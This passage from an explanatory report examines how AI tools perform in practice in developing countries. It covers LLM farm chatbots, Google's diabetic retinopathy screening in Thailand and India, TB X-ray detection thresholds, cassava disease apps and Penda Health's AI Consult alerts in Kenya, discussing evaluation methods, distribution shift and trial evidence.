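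recall = expert facts that the answer includes / all expert facts

precision = statements that match an expert fact / all statements in the answer

| Model | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 26.2% | 64.3% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 42.1% | 56.2% |
| GPT-4o mini, tuned on 12,000 expert examples | 50.3% | 53.3% |
| GPT-4o, tuned on 130,000 mixed examples | 58.7% | 54.9% |

Here "tuned" means trained further on farming facts. An expert answer contained about nine facts on average, so the untuned GPT-4o mini included between two and three of them and the tuned version between four and five. Tuning the same model on a larger mixture of 62,000 expert and machine-made examples reduced its recall to 23.6 per cent, below that of the untuned model.

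Improving recall lowered precision somewhat. The team considers this acceptable because leaving out a dose or a safety precaution is riskier than adding a slightly inexact recommendation. That is reasonable for safety precautions but less so for doses, because a farmer who gets no dose may ask someone or read the label, but may use a wrong dose without checking. Lower precision doesn't necessarily mean more wrong advice, though, since a statement that isn't in the expert's answer may still be true.

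The team therefore also checked how often answers to 200 pesticide questions directly contradicted the experts. The untuned models did so in 3.2 per cent of cases, compared with 1.4 per cent for tuned models with a second step that rewrote their facts in a friendlier and safer form. Chance could easily explain this difference, which amounts to about six cases against three. Even at the lower rate, 100,000 pesticide questions would produce 1,400 answers that contradict the experts.

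The same study gives good reason to distrust the older faithfulness score. On these questions, tuning lowered GPT-4o mini's faithfulness from 0.81 to 0.76 but raised its combined score for recall and precision from 37.2 to 51.8 per cent. A developer who chose by faithfulness would have kept the untuned version, which left out more of what the experts considered important. In a blind comparison, four agronomists preferred the tuned version in 203 of 308 cases.

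An AIEP test with 114 questions produced a much more favorable result. Agronomists in Kenya and India rated several LLMs very highly and found no significant differences between them. The two results conflict less than they seem to, because a general answer can seem sound to a reader and still omit most of the doses and dates that a farmer needs. The AIEP team also found it hard to write questions with a single right answer, because the answer depends so much on what grew in the field before, how much fertilizer the farmer has already applied and what the local shop sells.

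Digital Green's test used English questions about farming in Bihar, and the models it tested did worst on vegetables and on when to harvest. The models date from 2023 to 2025. Current ones may well have learned more facts, but these results can't show how many more, and learning more facts would not give them data on a particular farmer's soil. Concern about coverage predates all of these tests. Singh, Wang'ombe and colleagues criticized most farm chatbots for covering too few crops and regions, citing a 2023 *Nature Food* paper in which Tzachor and colleagues tested ChatGPT's advice for African farmers.

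Even an older model can do well when it has good information about a field. The University of Nebraska–Lincoln's *Can AI Improve Farm Decision-Making?* describes a farm-management contest in which a plot run on GPT-4o's decisions had above-average yields. The result comes from only one plot, and the researchers gave the model data on soil, weather and past performance that few smallholders have.

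### Why a harvest is slow and ambiguous feedback

Farmer.Chat users can rate an answer with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and staff study the conversations to improve the chatbot. These ratings can arrive within seconds, but the income from a harvest comes months later and also depends on rain, pests and prices.

A farmer may misjudge a chatbot's advice because weather can change her harvest more than the advice does. If she normally harvests ten bags, good advice that raises her yield by 10 per cent still leaves her with only 7.7 bags when drought cuts it by 30 per cent, and she may blame the chatbot. She may recommend it to her neighbours after bad advice lowers her yield by 10 per cent, if good rains raise it by 30 per cent and she harvests 11.7 bags.

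She could compare several seasons with the advice and several without it. If her yields vary by a standard deviation s from season to season, and the advice changes them by e, the number of seasons she needs of each kind for the difference to stand out (at two standard errors) is

n = 8 · (s/e)²

With s at 30 per cent and e at 10 per cent, n is 72. At two seasons a year, the comparison would take her 72 years.

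Splitting a field works much better, because both halves get the same rain and the crop sells at the same price. If the remaining variation in each half is 10 per cent, she needs eight seasons, or four years. Singh and colleagues found in 2024 that some of the farmers who pass on Farmer.Chat's advice to others first test it on a small part of their own land. This is sensible, though one season's trial reliably reveals only large effects. Such trials also suit a new seed or fertilizer better than a treatment for a family's only cow.

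Farmers may find out quickly whether advice about weeds and pests works. One woman in the 60 Decibels survey treated the area around her chicken house with a pesticide that Farmer.Chat recommended, and the ants disappeared. Farmers have to wait longer for evidence on advice about planting dates, varieties and soil.

Until there is evidence, people judge advice by whether it sounds right. Rural 21 reports that farmers trust Farmer.Chat more when it agrees with their own experience and with what other advisers tell them. This helps them spot bad advice, but it can also lead them to distrust correct advice that surprises them, such as a new planting date after the rains have shifted. A chatbot that explained its reasons would give farmers another way to judge its advice. *Two forms of critical AI literacy*, from the International Food Policy Research Institute (IFPRI), argues that farmers who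 can't see the reason for a recommendation can only trust it blindly or ignore it.

Developers could learn much faster than any one farmer by combining results from thousands of harvests. They would have to contact users after the season, including those who had stopped using the chatbot, and compare them with similar farmers who never had it.

### Testing at three levels

In May 2026, CGIAR, the international network of farm research centres to which IFPRI belongs, published *Beyond the model* by R. Kpodo and colleagues. It reports a suggestion from an online meeting of researchers and developers to test chatbots more broadly, at three levels. The model level covers factual accuracy and reasoning, including how an LLM handles uncertain or ambiguous questions. The system level covers whether farmers find the whole service relevant and usable. The process level covers governance, risk management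 and the role of human experts.

Their main example of a fault that an accuracy test would miss comes from Precision Development, a non-profit that advises farmers by phone. Users of one of its apps had trouble finding the temperature, price and language options because they tapped the text labels, when only the icons beside them worked. Farmers who can't find their own language in the app don't benefit from its advice, even if the advice is accurate.

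Applied to the faults described above, the three levels would divide the work roughly like this:

| Fault | Test that could catch it |
|---|---|
| Wrong pesticide dose | Model: compare answers with experts' facts |
| "Mushroom" becomes "mosquitoes" | System: run farmers' own recordings through every step |
| Advice needs inputs the farmer can't buy | System: ask farmers what they did with it, and why |
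| Less-schooled farmers understand less | Process: report results separately for each group |
| Harvest or income falls | None of the three |

The last row is the main gap in the proposal, which suggests indicators such as trust, adoption and women's participation, but not yields or income. Collis and colleagues fill this gap by adding a stage of randomized trials after the laboratory tests and user surveys. IFPRI's *From Pilots to Proof* (2026) reports a similar call in India to measure real-world outcomes instead of adoption.

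### Yields and income

No randomized trial of an LLM chatbot for farmers appears to have reported results on yields or income. The most impressive figures are self-reported. By February 2025, over 87,000 African farmers had used Virtual Agronomist, a WhatsApp service that plans fertilizer use, and users reported yields 1.4 to 1.9 times those of non-users. The World Bank's *Can AI give small scale producers the right advice?* puts the yield gain at 1.6 times, with profits up to 4.7 times higher, and calls the evidence from early projects compelling.

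It is too early to say that the service increases harvests. Farmers who sign up for a fertilizer plan are probably more likely than others to have a smartphone, money for fertilizer and an interest in farming well. If users harvest 16 bags and non-users harvest 10, users harvest 60 per cent more. But if the users already harvested 14 bags before they joined, the service added at most 14 per cent.

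The World Bank also mentions that Kisan e-Mitra, the Indian government's chatbot, has resolved over 8.2 million queries. These were about payments from a government programme, so the number doesn't show whether AI gives good farming advice.

There is better evidence for older forms of digital advice. Devex's *Customized digital advice can help farmers adapt and thrive* refers to more than 15 randomized trials of text messages, videos and recorded calls, and to a meta-analysis that found higher yields overall, although some services had limited effects. Singh, Wang'ombe and colleagues cite a Kenyan case in which text-message reminders raised sugarcane yields by 8 per cent. These results make it plausible that a good chatbot could help. But experts prepare this kind of advice in advance, so the trials provide little evidence about the harm from answers that nobody has checked.

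The main test of Farmer.Chat is under way in Nakuru County, Kenya. *Improving smallholder agriculture with generative AI* (Abate, 2025) registers a trial in 600 villages, with a planned sample of 3,000, that runs until 31 March 2027. Farmers in 300 randomly chosen villages get the app and some help with asking questions. Half of the villages with the app and half of those without it also get a short video about a local farmer, meant to raise aspirations. The team has since added sessions in 100 of the app villages for users to compare experiences and give Digital Green feedback, so the trial may also show whether a better feedback channel helps.

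The trial's primary outcomes are use of advice, farming knowledge and practices, and farmers' ability to make decisions. Yields and income are secondary, possibly because effects on them are hard to detect. In a similar trial, *Leveraging the Transformational Potential of AI to Empower Small-Scale Farmers in Ethiopia* (2026) plans to follow about 2,600 households in 317 villages until January 2028, but even a sample of that size is expected to detect only changes in farm revenue of at least 21 per cent. The registered figures imply that the standard deviation of annual revenue is about 122,000 birr, more than the average of 103,000.

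The Kenyan trial compares larger groups. If revenue varies as much in Nakuru, the trial could detect an average change as small as about 16 per cent across all households in the app villages. If only half of them use Farmer.Chat, the users' revenue would have to change by about 32 per cent to produce that average. The trial would probably not detect an 8 per cent gain, like the sugarcane farmers', or a loss of the same size.

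Larger trials are possible. *The impact of digital agricultural extension service* (Cole, Goldberg and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomized trial of an earlier phone-based service among 13,675 rice farmers in Odisha, India. If outcomes varied as much as they did in Ethiopia, a trial of that size could detect a change of roughly 7.5 per cent.

*AI Advisory, Risk Communication, and Investment under Uncertainty* (Chamberlin, Gebrekidan and Oyinbo, 2026) describes a planned trial in Nigeria of whether chatbots should be more open about risk. The trial will compare four versions of a chatbot service among 1,680 maize-growing households. One version recommends a fertilizer package and gives a single estimate of the return. The other three also explain how much the return could vary with harvests and prices, and two of them add a video or an investment game to help farmers think about risk. Yields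 and profit margins are among the primary outcomes. Because every group gets a chatbot, the trial can't measure whether having one is better than having none. It could show whether farmers invest more wisely when they understand that following good advice doesn't guarantee a good harvest.

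## Diagnosis from images: eyes, lungs and cassava leaves

A farming chatbot depends on how well a farmer describes the problem. Tools that work from a photograph or an X-ray don't need a description, but the image has to resemble the ones the developers trained them on. Google's eye-screening software in Thailand is a well-documented case where many images differed from the training images.

Diabetes can damage the blood vessels of the retina, a condition called diabetic retinopathy that can lead to blindness if doctors don't catch it early. Thailand had about 4.5 million people with diabetes but only 200 retinal specialists, half of them in Bangkok, according to *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* (2019). Most patients lived at least 100 km from the provincial hospitals where eye doctors typically work. Nurses photographed patients' eyes at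 check-ups and sent the pictures to a specialist elsewhere, and results could take up to ten weeks. Google's model could, in principle, give a result in under ten minutes.

### High accuracy on readable photographs

A screening test's sensitivity is the share of ill people it flags, and its specificity is the share of healthy people it clears. In the 2019 Thai test, the model's sensitivity for moderate or worse retinopathy was 96.9 per cent and its specificity was 95.6 per cent, according to *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India* (Brant, Singh and colleagues, 2025), which compares these figures with its own results.

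That test used 25,326 stored photographs from Thailand's national screening programme, all of them clear enough to grade. In a clinic, the software first checks each photograph's quality and rejects those below a set threshold. That threshold affects the accuracy that developers report. Suppose a model is 97 per cent accurate on 700 sharp photographs and 80 per cent accurate on 300 blurred ones. Its reported accuracy is 97 per cent if it rejects the blurred photographs and 92 per cent if it reads all 1,000.

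Rejecting doubtful photographs is a reasonable defence against distribution shift, since the model gives no reading for pictures unlike its training data. But in this example, avoiding 60 wrong readings leaves 300 people without a result, and somebody has to decide what happens to them.

### Eleven Thai clinics

In *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) observed and interviewed nurses who used the system at 11 clinics. The team visited regularly over eight months in the provinces of Pathum Thani and Chiang Mai (Beede, 2020, *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*).

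The software rejected more than a fifth of the photographs, according to *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020), an MIT Technology Review article on the study. The developers had trained the software on high-quality scans, but the nurses photographed dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light. Some nurses spent time retaking or editing rejected pictures. They were especially frustrated when the software rejected a photograph in which they could see no sign of disease.

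The clinics also had to upload each photograph to Google's model over the internet, and several had slow connections. One nurse said that patients had been waiting since 6 a.m. and that the clinic screened only ten in the first two hours. That is an average of 12 minutes per patient, when a result was supposed to take ten.

At first, a patient with a rejected photograph had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day. A day labourer without a car could lose a day's pay and have to pay for a long journey because the room had been too dark for a usable photograph. Patients could also fear that they had an eye disease. The researchers then changed the procedure so that a specialist reviewed each rejected photograph together with the patient's records before anyone had to travel. Beede says this reduced unnecessary journeys, but gives no count. The change also returned to specialists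 some of the work that the software was meant to take off them.

The rejections were a failure at an intermediate step, and nobody measured how many patients skipped the second appointment or whether any of them lost sight as a result. Nurses at least knew when the software had failed, because it notified them, and they could complain to the researchers on site. The system also worked well for some staff. One nurse had screened 1,000 patients on her own, and Beede said the tool made her "unstoppable".

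### Later results in Thailand and India

In *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, Ruamviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues (2022) report how accurately the system screened 7,651 patients at nine Thai primary care sites between December 2018 and March 2020. Retinal specialists checked every image for safety, and a separate panel of specialists provided the reference diagnosis. The software caught 91.4 per cent of patients with sight-threatening disease, compared with 84.8 per cent for the specialists who checked the images (p = 0.024), with almost the same specificity. Bad light and slow connections therefore did not make the system less accurate than the specialists. But 31.5 per cent of patients were referred because of disease, an unreadable photograph or poor eyesight.

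A change in the mix of patients may also affect accuracy. Limwattanayingyong, Nganthavee and colleagues (2020), in *Longitudinal Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy in a Nationwide Screening Program*, tested the model on Thai patients from two consecutive rounds of screening. Its sensitivity was 95.0 per cent in the first round and 90.1 per cent in the second. It may have fallen because the first round sent people with obvious disease for treatment, leaving newer and subtler cases for the second. Chance may also explain part of the drop.

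The most recent large check comes from the southern Indian state of Tamil Nadu, where Google's system had screened over 600,000 people. Brant and colleagues, most of whom worked for Google or its partners, drew a random sample of 4,537 photographs from 2019 to 2023 and had three American ophthalmologists grade each one. Among the readable photographs, the system had a sensitivity of 97.0 per cent and a specificity of 96.4 per cent for severe disease. It would have referred all 146 patients with severe disease, although it underestimated the severity of four cases. Because the sample included only 146 such patients, the true share that the system fails to refer could still be as high as 2 per cent.

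But the system called 20.9 per cent of the photographs unreadable, about the same share as in Thailand. In the sample, it rejected 947 photographs and found moderate or worse retinopathy in 674. An unreadable eye led to a referral, so bad photographs may have sent as many people to a specialist as retinopathy did. (Staff could take up to three photographs of each eye and then use drops to widen the pupil, so a rejected photograph didn't always mean a referral.)

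### What a better model could recover

The ophthalmologists found only 596 of the 4,537 photographs unreadable, so they could grade at least 351 of the 947 that the system rejected. Brant and colleagues say that the quality threshold can be adjusted for each institution. Lowering it, or training the model on more imperfect photographs, could let the system grade many of these 351, but would probably make it less accurate.

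The other 596 are a harder problem, because retraining can't help the software find a blood vessel that the camera didn't record. Age was the main risk factor. The system rejected 32.5 per cent of photographs of people over 60, compared with 14.9 per cent for younger people. Brant and colleagues suggest this is because older people more often have clouding in the eye, such as a cataract, or pupils that don't open fully. About a third of their patients were over 60. In a clinic where two-thirds were, the same software would reject about 27 per cent of photographs, with the same cameras and staff.

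Better cameras and lighting would probably help, but there is no clean measurement of how much. *Influence of Different Types of Retinal Cameras* reports that the Thai programme's cameras range from 2 to 18 megapixels, so results from one clinic may not apply at another.

Brant and colleagues list results from an earlier study at two sites in India, where the second version of the model was slightly better than the first at detecting retinopathy and its specificity was about three percentage points higher. The second version also detected a few more cases of diabetic macular oedema, a swelling of the central retina, but its specificity for that condition fell from 90.7 to 85.0 per cent at one site and from 92.5 to 88.1 per cent at the other.

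The slow connections are a simpler problem, because the model can run on a device in the clinic. The International Centre for Eye Health's *Comparing AI Models for Diabetic Retinopathy Detection* (2026) describes an independent test of four commercial systems on 2,068 photographs from Tanzania. One of the systems works offline as standard, and another has an offline version.

In the same test, the four systems, all with European approval, had sensitivities from 83.9 to 93.7 per cent and specificities from 70.3 to 79.0 per cent. The system that caught the most disease also raised the most false alarms. At these specificities, screening 900 healthy people would lead to between 189 and 267 unnecessary referrals. Without the photographs that human graders considered unreadable, all four systems had a sensitivity above 91 per cent, so image quality again accounts for part of the gap. These four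 may be better than average, because the researchers started with 26 systems and several developers declined to take part or didn't reply.

### Getting patients to a specialist

An accurate diagnosis can save a patient's sight only if treatment follows. In *Artificial intelligence deployment in diabetic retinopathy*, a comment on the Thai results, Yuan and Lee (2022) called benefits such as better attendance at referrals "implied but unproven". They also pointed out that a country may not have enough specialists to treat the extra patients that screening finds.

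There is now good evidence that AI screening helps more people with diabetes reach specialist eye clinics. The London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine announced the results of a Tanzanian randomized trial in October 2026, in *AI screening helps more people with diabetes access sight-saving eye care*. The trial included 2,378 people in a screening programme covering 24 hospitals. Among those with disease that needed a referral, 35.9 per cent of the AI group reached a specialist clinic within eight weeks, compared with 18.2 per cent of the standard screening group. Those in the AI group who went got there after an average of 10.9 days, compared with 36.9 days in the standard group.

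The software itself may not account for all of the benefit. The International Centre for Eye Health's *Artificial Intelligence for DR detection in LMICs* explains that patients in the AI group got their result at once and could discuss it with a health worker, while the others received a phone call weeks later. A human grader on site might have had a similar effect, but Tanzania has too few graders, so speed is a real advantage of the software. The review *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Management of Diabetic Retinopathy* reports that in an earlier randomized trial in Rwanda, too, more patients took up a referral when AI gave the result immediately (51.5 per cent, compared with 39.6 per cent otherwise).

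These trials measured attendance rather than eyesight, and almost two-thirds of the Tanzanian patients who needed a specialist still didn't reach one in time. Low attendance limits how much a more accurate model could achieve. Suppose a screen catches 90 of every 100 ill people and 36 per cent of those go to a specialist, so about 32 get care. If the screen caught 95, about 34 would get care. If attendance rose to 50 per cent instead, 45 would.

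In Thailand, the programme has moved from research to licensing. Google's *How AI is making eyesight-saving care more accessible in resource-constrained settings* reports that in 2024 the company licensed the model to three companies in India and Thailand. They aim to provide 6 million free screenings over ten years, but still had to get local approvals. Wang (2025) announced in *Google and Perceptra partner for 1 million AI screenings for diabetic retinopathy* that about 1 million of these are for Thailand, through Perceptra, a local company. Thailand now has about 6 million people with diabetes and aims to screen 60 per cent of them each year. That would require about 36 million screenings over ten years, of which the 1 million from Google's programme would be about 3 per cent.

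In November 2026 the Thai health ministry signed an agreement with the drug company Bayer with the aim of expanding AI retinal screening from 2 million people to 4 million, according to the Thai news site Sanook (2026). It is unclear how much of this screening will use Google's model.

### X-ray scores and tuberculosis tests

Perceptra also makes software that reads chest X-rays. According to a promotional article on the Thai news site Bangkokbiznews (2026), 611 Thai hospitals use it. One of its main purposes is to find tuberculosis (TB). Laboratories confirm TB by testing sputum, the mucus coughed up from the lungs. Testing everyone would be expensive, so screening teams often take X-rays first and send only people whose X-rays look suspicious for a sputum test.

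The software gives each X-ray an abnormality score, from 0 to 1 or from 0 to 100 depending on the product. Scott and colleagues (2025) explain that each programme then chooses a threshold and considers anyone who scores above it to be at greater risk of TB. With a lower threshold, a programme catches more people with TB but also sends more healthy people for a test.

A threshold that suits one population may be wrong for another:

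- Past TB often leaves scars that resemble active disease, so people who have recovered get high scores and specificity falls.
- HIV can make active TB look mild on an X-ray, because a weakened immune system does less of the damage that shows up. Some ill people then get low scores and sensitivity falls.
- Older people have more scars and other lung diseases, which can raise the scores of those without TB.

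Suppose that, at a given threshold, specificity is 75 per cent for people who have never had TB and 25 per cent for people who have recovered from it. If one in ten people without active TB has had it before, overall specificity is 0.9 × 75 + 0.1 × 25 = 70 per cent. If half of them have, it falls to 50 per cent, even though the software's specificity for each group is unchanged.

The consequences depend on the prevalence, which is the share of people screened who have the disease. The share of positives who are truly ill is

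(sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

If 2 per cent of 10,000 people have TB and sensitivity is 90 per cent, the two specificities give:

| | Specificity 70% | Specificity 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Ill people above the threshold | 180 | 180 |
| Healthy people above the threshold | 2,940 | 4,900 |
| Sputum tests needed | 3,120 | 5,080 |
| Share of positives who are ill | 5.8% | 3.5% |
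| Tests for each case found | 17 | 28 |

The programme has to pay for 63 per cent more tests to find the same 180 people. If it can afford only 3,120 tests and gives them to people chosen at random from those above the threshold, it will find about 111 of the 180.

Raising the threshold would reduce the number of tests but miss more ill people. If a higher threshold restored specificity to 70 per cent and lowered sensitivity to 75 per cent, the programme would need only 3,090 tests but would find 150 cases instead of 180. A local threshold lets a programme balance missed cases against wasted tests, but it can't help the software distinguish an old scar from a new infection.

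A new product or a software update can also make an old threshold wrong. *Computer-aided detection of tuberculosis from chest radiographs in a tuberculosis prevalence survey* (2024) tested 12 products on X-rays from 774 South Africans, of whom 258 had confirmed TB. The best two had an AUC near 0.9, meaning they ranked an ill person above a healthy one about 90 per cent of the time. Three scored below 0.8. Suitable thresholds differed between products and between versions of the same product. If an update raises every score by 0.1, the ranking and the AUC stay the same, but a clinic that keeps its threshold at 0.5 will start testing people who used to score 0.4.

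### What the World Health Organization advises

The World Health Organization (WHO) has said since 2021 that software may replace human readers of chest X-rays when screening people aged 15 and over for TB. WHO (2021) made the recommendation conditional and rated the certainty of the evidence, which came from three independent evaluations of three products, as low. WHO's *Summary of the evidence and rationale* explains that the evaluations had to use X-rays that software developers had never had access to, so that no product could do well by having trained on the test X-rays. WHO (2025) kept the recommendation.

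Many new TB detection products and versions have come out since 2021. In 2024 WHO invited manufacturers to submit their software for independent testing, and it approved six products the next year, according to EATG's *WHO approves six software products for the computer-aided detection of TB*. This helps a health ministry avoid the weakest products, but the ministry still has to find the right threshold for its own population.

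A WHO research programme published a toolkit in 2021, *Determining the local calibration of computer-assisted detection (CAD) thresholds and other parameters*. To calibrate a threshold properly, a screening programme has to compare CAD scores with sputum test results, including those of low scorers it would normally send home. Carnimeo, Phillips and colleagues (2026), in *Computer-aided detection pragmatic threshold calibration in TB active case finding*, developed a more practical procedure for a crowded district of Manila, which suggests the full procedure is too demanding for some programmes.

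Screening in Uganda shows how much missing sputum results can matter. *Optimizing implementation of artificial intelligence-informed digital X-ray screening for tuberculosis* (2023) reports on 15,375 people who had X-rays in their communities. The team first offered sputum tests to people with an AI score above 0.5, then lowered the threshold to 0.2 and later 0.1 for research. Only 1,748 people had a valid sputum result, and 157 of them had TB.

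The team did not test people who scored below 0.1. Its main analysis assumed that they were all healthy, and alternative analyses assumed that 0.1 or 0.5 per cent of them had TB. Suppose 10,000 people scored below 0.1. At 0.1 per cent, ten of them would have TB, so the software would have caught at most 157 of 167 cases, or 94 per cent. At 0.5 per cent, it would have caught at most 157 of 207, or 76 per cent. (This leaves out untested people with higher scores, whose results the team estimated.) The software's apparent sensitivity therefore depends heavily on the assumed TB rate among people nobody tested. This is another case of the selective labels problem. *Performance of universal and stratified computer-aided detection thresholds* (2025), a study of screening in Uganda that also tests separate thresholds by age and sex, cites the lack of results from low scorers as an obstacle to measuring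 accuracy.

Routine use makes the problem worse. A small hospital on the Thai island of Ko Tao uses Perceptra's software for annual health checks on 4,000 to 5,000 workers. Its director told Bangkokbiznews that doctors used to read every X-ray but now re-read only the 10 to 20 that look suspicious. If the software misses a case, the hospital will probably find out only when the worker becomes ill enough to come back. Re-reading a random 100 cleared X-rays each year would give the hospital some chance of noticing a serious fault in the software.

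### Cassava leaves, in the laboratory and in the field

Phone apps that diagnose crop disease had an even larger gap between laboratory and field accuracy. In 2016, Mohanty, Hughes and Salathé trained a model on about 54,000 photographs of single leaves against plain backgrounds. It identified the crop and its disease correctly in over 99 per cent of similar photographs it had not seen, but in only about 31 per cent of photographs taken under other conditions. A photograph from a field may contain overlapping leaves, soil, shadows and a farmer's hand. A model can also learn to rely on the background or lighting if these differ between diseases in the training set.

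PlantVillage Nuru, a free app from Penn State University and several international farming organizations, diagnoses plants in the field and works without an internet connection. *Accuracy of a Smartphone-Based Object Detection Model, PlantVillage Nuru* (2020) compared it with people in East Africa, on two viral diseases of cassava and on damage from green mites:

| | Correct diagnoses |
|---|---|
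| Nuru | 65% |
| Nuru, six leaves per plant | 74–88% |
| Extension workers | 40–58% |
| Farmers | 18–31% |

The app was wrong about a third of the time, but it did better than the people a farmer would otherwise ask. That comparison is more useful than one with a laboratory accuracy figure of 99 per cent. The test covered the 2020 version and measured diagnoses rather than harvests.

The improvement from checking six leaves required no new camera or training data. Symptoms often appear on only some of a plant's leaves. Suppose the app detects disease on 40 per cent of the leaves of a sick plant and wrongly reports it on 5 per cent of the leaves of a healthy one. If half of the plants are sick, a diagnosis from one leaf is right 68 per cent of the time. If the app checks six leaves and reports disease when at least two look infected, it catches 77 per cent of sick plants, wrongly flags 3 per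 cent of healthy ones, and is right 87 per cent of the time.

If the app flagged a plant whenever at least one of its six leaves looked suspicious, it would catch 95 per cent of sick plants but also flag 26 per cent of healthy ones. The calculation assumes that errors on different leaves are independent, which may not be true, since a dirty lens or harsh midday sun affects all six photographs.

Cassava brown streak disease can rot a plant's roots while its leaves look almost healthy, and photographing more leaves won't reveal the disease if it hasn't reached them. Farmers grow new cassava from cuttings of old stems, so a farmer who trusts a clean result could plant infected cuttings across her next field and might not discover the mistake until she digs up the roots many months later.

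## AI Consult in Penda Health's clinics in Kenya

Penda Health, a private chain of 16 low-cost clinics in and around Nairobi, uses a decision-support tool called AI Consult for common complaints that a photograph or an X-ray can't settle, such as a fever or a stomach ache. While a clinician types notes, an LLM checks them for possible mistakes and alerts the clinician if it finds one. The clinician decides how to respond.

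Most of these clinicians are clinical officers, not doctors. They have three years of training and a year of supervised practice, and they diagnose, prescribe and refer patients on their own. Kenya relies on them because doctors are scarce. Sub-Saharan Africa has about 0.3 doctors for every 1,000 people, compared with an average of 3.9 in the mostly rich countries of the OECD. In NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians*, Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer at Penda, says her team may see five or six patients an hour, often without a specialist to ask.

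### From a button to a traffic light

In the first version, which Penda launched in February 2024, officers had to press a button to get advice. The share of visits in which they did so rose from 4 to 47 per cent in eight months, according to *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns* (Obong’o, Njenga and colleagues, 2026). Some officers used it only for difficult cases. Any tool that gives advice only on request has this weakness, because an officer who is confidently wrong won't ask.

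Officers rated about a third of AI Consult's replies, and 99.5 per cent of those ratings were positive. But in *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), a panel of physicians reviewed 1,469 visits and found potentially harmful advice in 7.8 per cent of them. Officers adopted 58 per cent of the harmful advice at least in part, but only 22 per cent of the beneficial advice.

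Officers may have seemed to prefer bad advice because they could often "adopt" it without changing anything, whereas good advice usually requires a change of plan. When the researchers rechecked the most serious cases, they found that most were omissions, such as AI Consult endorsing a wrong treatment that the officer had already written down.

Some of the LLM's other mistakes came from distribution shift. It read "FGC", an officer's shorthand for "fair general condition", as female genital circumcision. It also flagged an oxygen level of 95 per cent as abnormal, although Nairobi is about 1,800 metres above sea level, where lower readings are expected.

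The second version, from January 2025, runs in the background of every visit:

1. The officer finishes a part of the record, such as the symptoms, the diagnosis or the medicines, and moves to the next.
2. The software sends the record so far, without the patient's name, to GPT-4o. The instructions include Kenyan guidelines, Penda's own procedures and examples of each level of alert.
3. The LLM returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action, on average in under three seconds.
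4. Green appears as a tick and yellow as a bell that the officer can open or ignore. Red is a pop-up that the officer has to acknowledge before continuing.
5. The officer keeps or changes the decision. If the record changes, the software checks it again.

OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025) describes a patient whose officer had diagnosed tonsillitis but hadn't mentioned the anaemia shown by the blood test. After the alert, the officer added iron-deficiency anaemia to the diagnosis. Njeri describes a yellow alert about a four-month-old boy who had a fast heartbeat. She had thought he had a cold, but she listened to his heart and heard a murmur, and a specialist confirmed a heart defect.

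### Only what the officer writes down

In both examples the clue was already in the record. The LLM can't see or question the patient, so if an officer never asks about chest pain, or asks but doesn't type the answer, the LLM can't take it into account. It can sometimes detect that information is missing, and Penda set it to give a red alert when vital signs are missing. Early versions also gave red alerts for missing details of the patient's history, but Penda relaxed that rule because officers would have had to write far longer notes.

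Some officers were used to writing up a visit afterwards, when the patient might already have collected the medicines, so Penda had to coach them to type during the visit.

*Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes* tested LLMs on written Kenyan cases and concluded that leading models can work well in front-line African health care. Such tests are useful for comparing models, but a written case already contains the facts that a busy officer might leave out.

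### Fewer errors in the records

Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, studied the new version in 15 clinics from 30 January to 18 April 2025. Penda gave it to a random half of the officers in each clinic. For the other half, the software logged its alerts without showing them. The published total of 39,849 visits is probably a mistake for 39,579, the sum of the two groups.

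A panel of 108 physicians, 29 of them from Kenya, rated the records of 5,666 randomly chosen visits without knowing which officers had the tool. The results below are for March and April, after a month in which officers got used to it:

| Type of error | Without the tool | With the tool | Relative reduction (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 28% | 19% | 32% (22 to 41) |
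| Tests | 35% | 31% | 10% (1 to 19) |
| Diagnosis | 35% | 29% | 16% (7 to 24) |
| Treatment | 57% | 49% | 13% (7 to 18) |

(The error rates follow from the reductions and the published number of visits needed to avoid one error.)

A reviewer for *Editor's Pick*, a research digest from the University of California, San Francisco, thought the high error rates and an unusual way of measuring errors might have inflated the reductions. The physicians also often disagreed with one another. Agreement between two physicians on whether a treatment error had occurred was only 0.22, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. However, random disagreement makes a real difference harder to see and wouldn't create a false one.

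It would be a more serious problem if the raters preferred fuller notes. By the end of the study, the typical note was about 600 characters with the tool and 490 without. If two officers each examine a child's throat but only one records the exam, that officer would get the better rating, even though both children received the same care.

Korom and colleagues found 21.5 per cent fewer treatment errors with AI Consult when GPT-4.1 rated the visits, and 12.7 per cent fewer when physicians did. They suggest Goodhart's law may explain the difference, since officers had revised their notes in response to one LLM and another LLM then graded them. OpenAI funded the study, chose the physicians and took part in the analysis, which is another reason to want an independent test.

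Penda also phones patients eight days after a visit. About 39 per cent answered. Among them, 3.8 per cent of patients whose officer had the tool said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3 per cent of patients whose officer didn't. Chance could easily explain the difference (p = 0.23).

The follow-up also showed a risk in using patients' behaviour as a proxy for good care. Of the patients whose medicines the physicians considered inappropriate, 7.9 per cent looked for care elsewhere, compared with 12.3 per cent of those who got only appropriate medicines. A clinic that tried to minimize the share of patients who look elsewhere might hand out unnecessary antibiotics.

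### Getting officers to heed the alerts

At first the alerts changed little. Penda tracked the share of visits that ended with an unresolved red alert, which it called the "left in red" rate. In the first weeks the rate was 35 to 40 per cent whether or not officers could see the alerts. Treatment errors fell by 4.3 per cent in that first month, and the confidence interval (−3.0 to 11.1) included zero.

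Penda made the software faster and more reliable. From March, it also had respected colleagues explain the tool and coach others. It told officers their own left-in-red rate and how it ranked among their peers, which surprised many of them. The rate fell to 20 per cent among officers with the tool and stayed at about 40 per cent among the rest.

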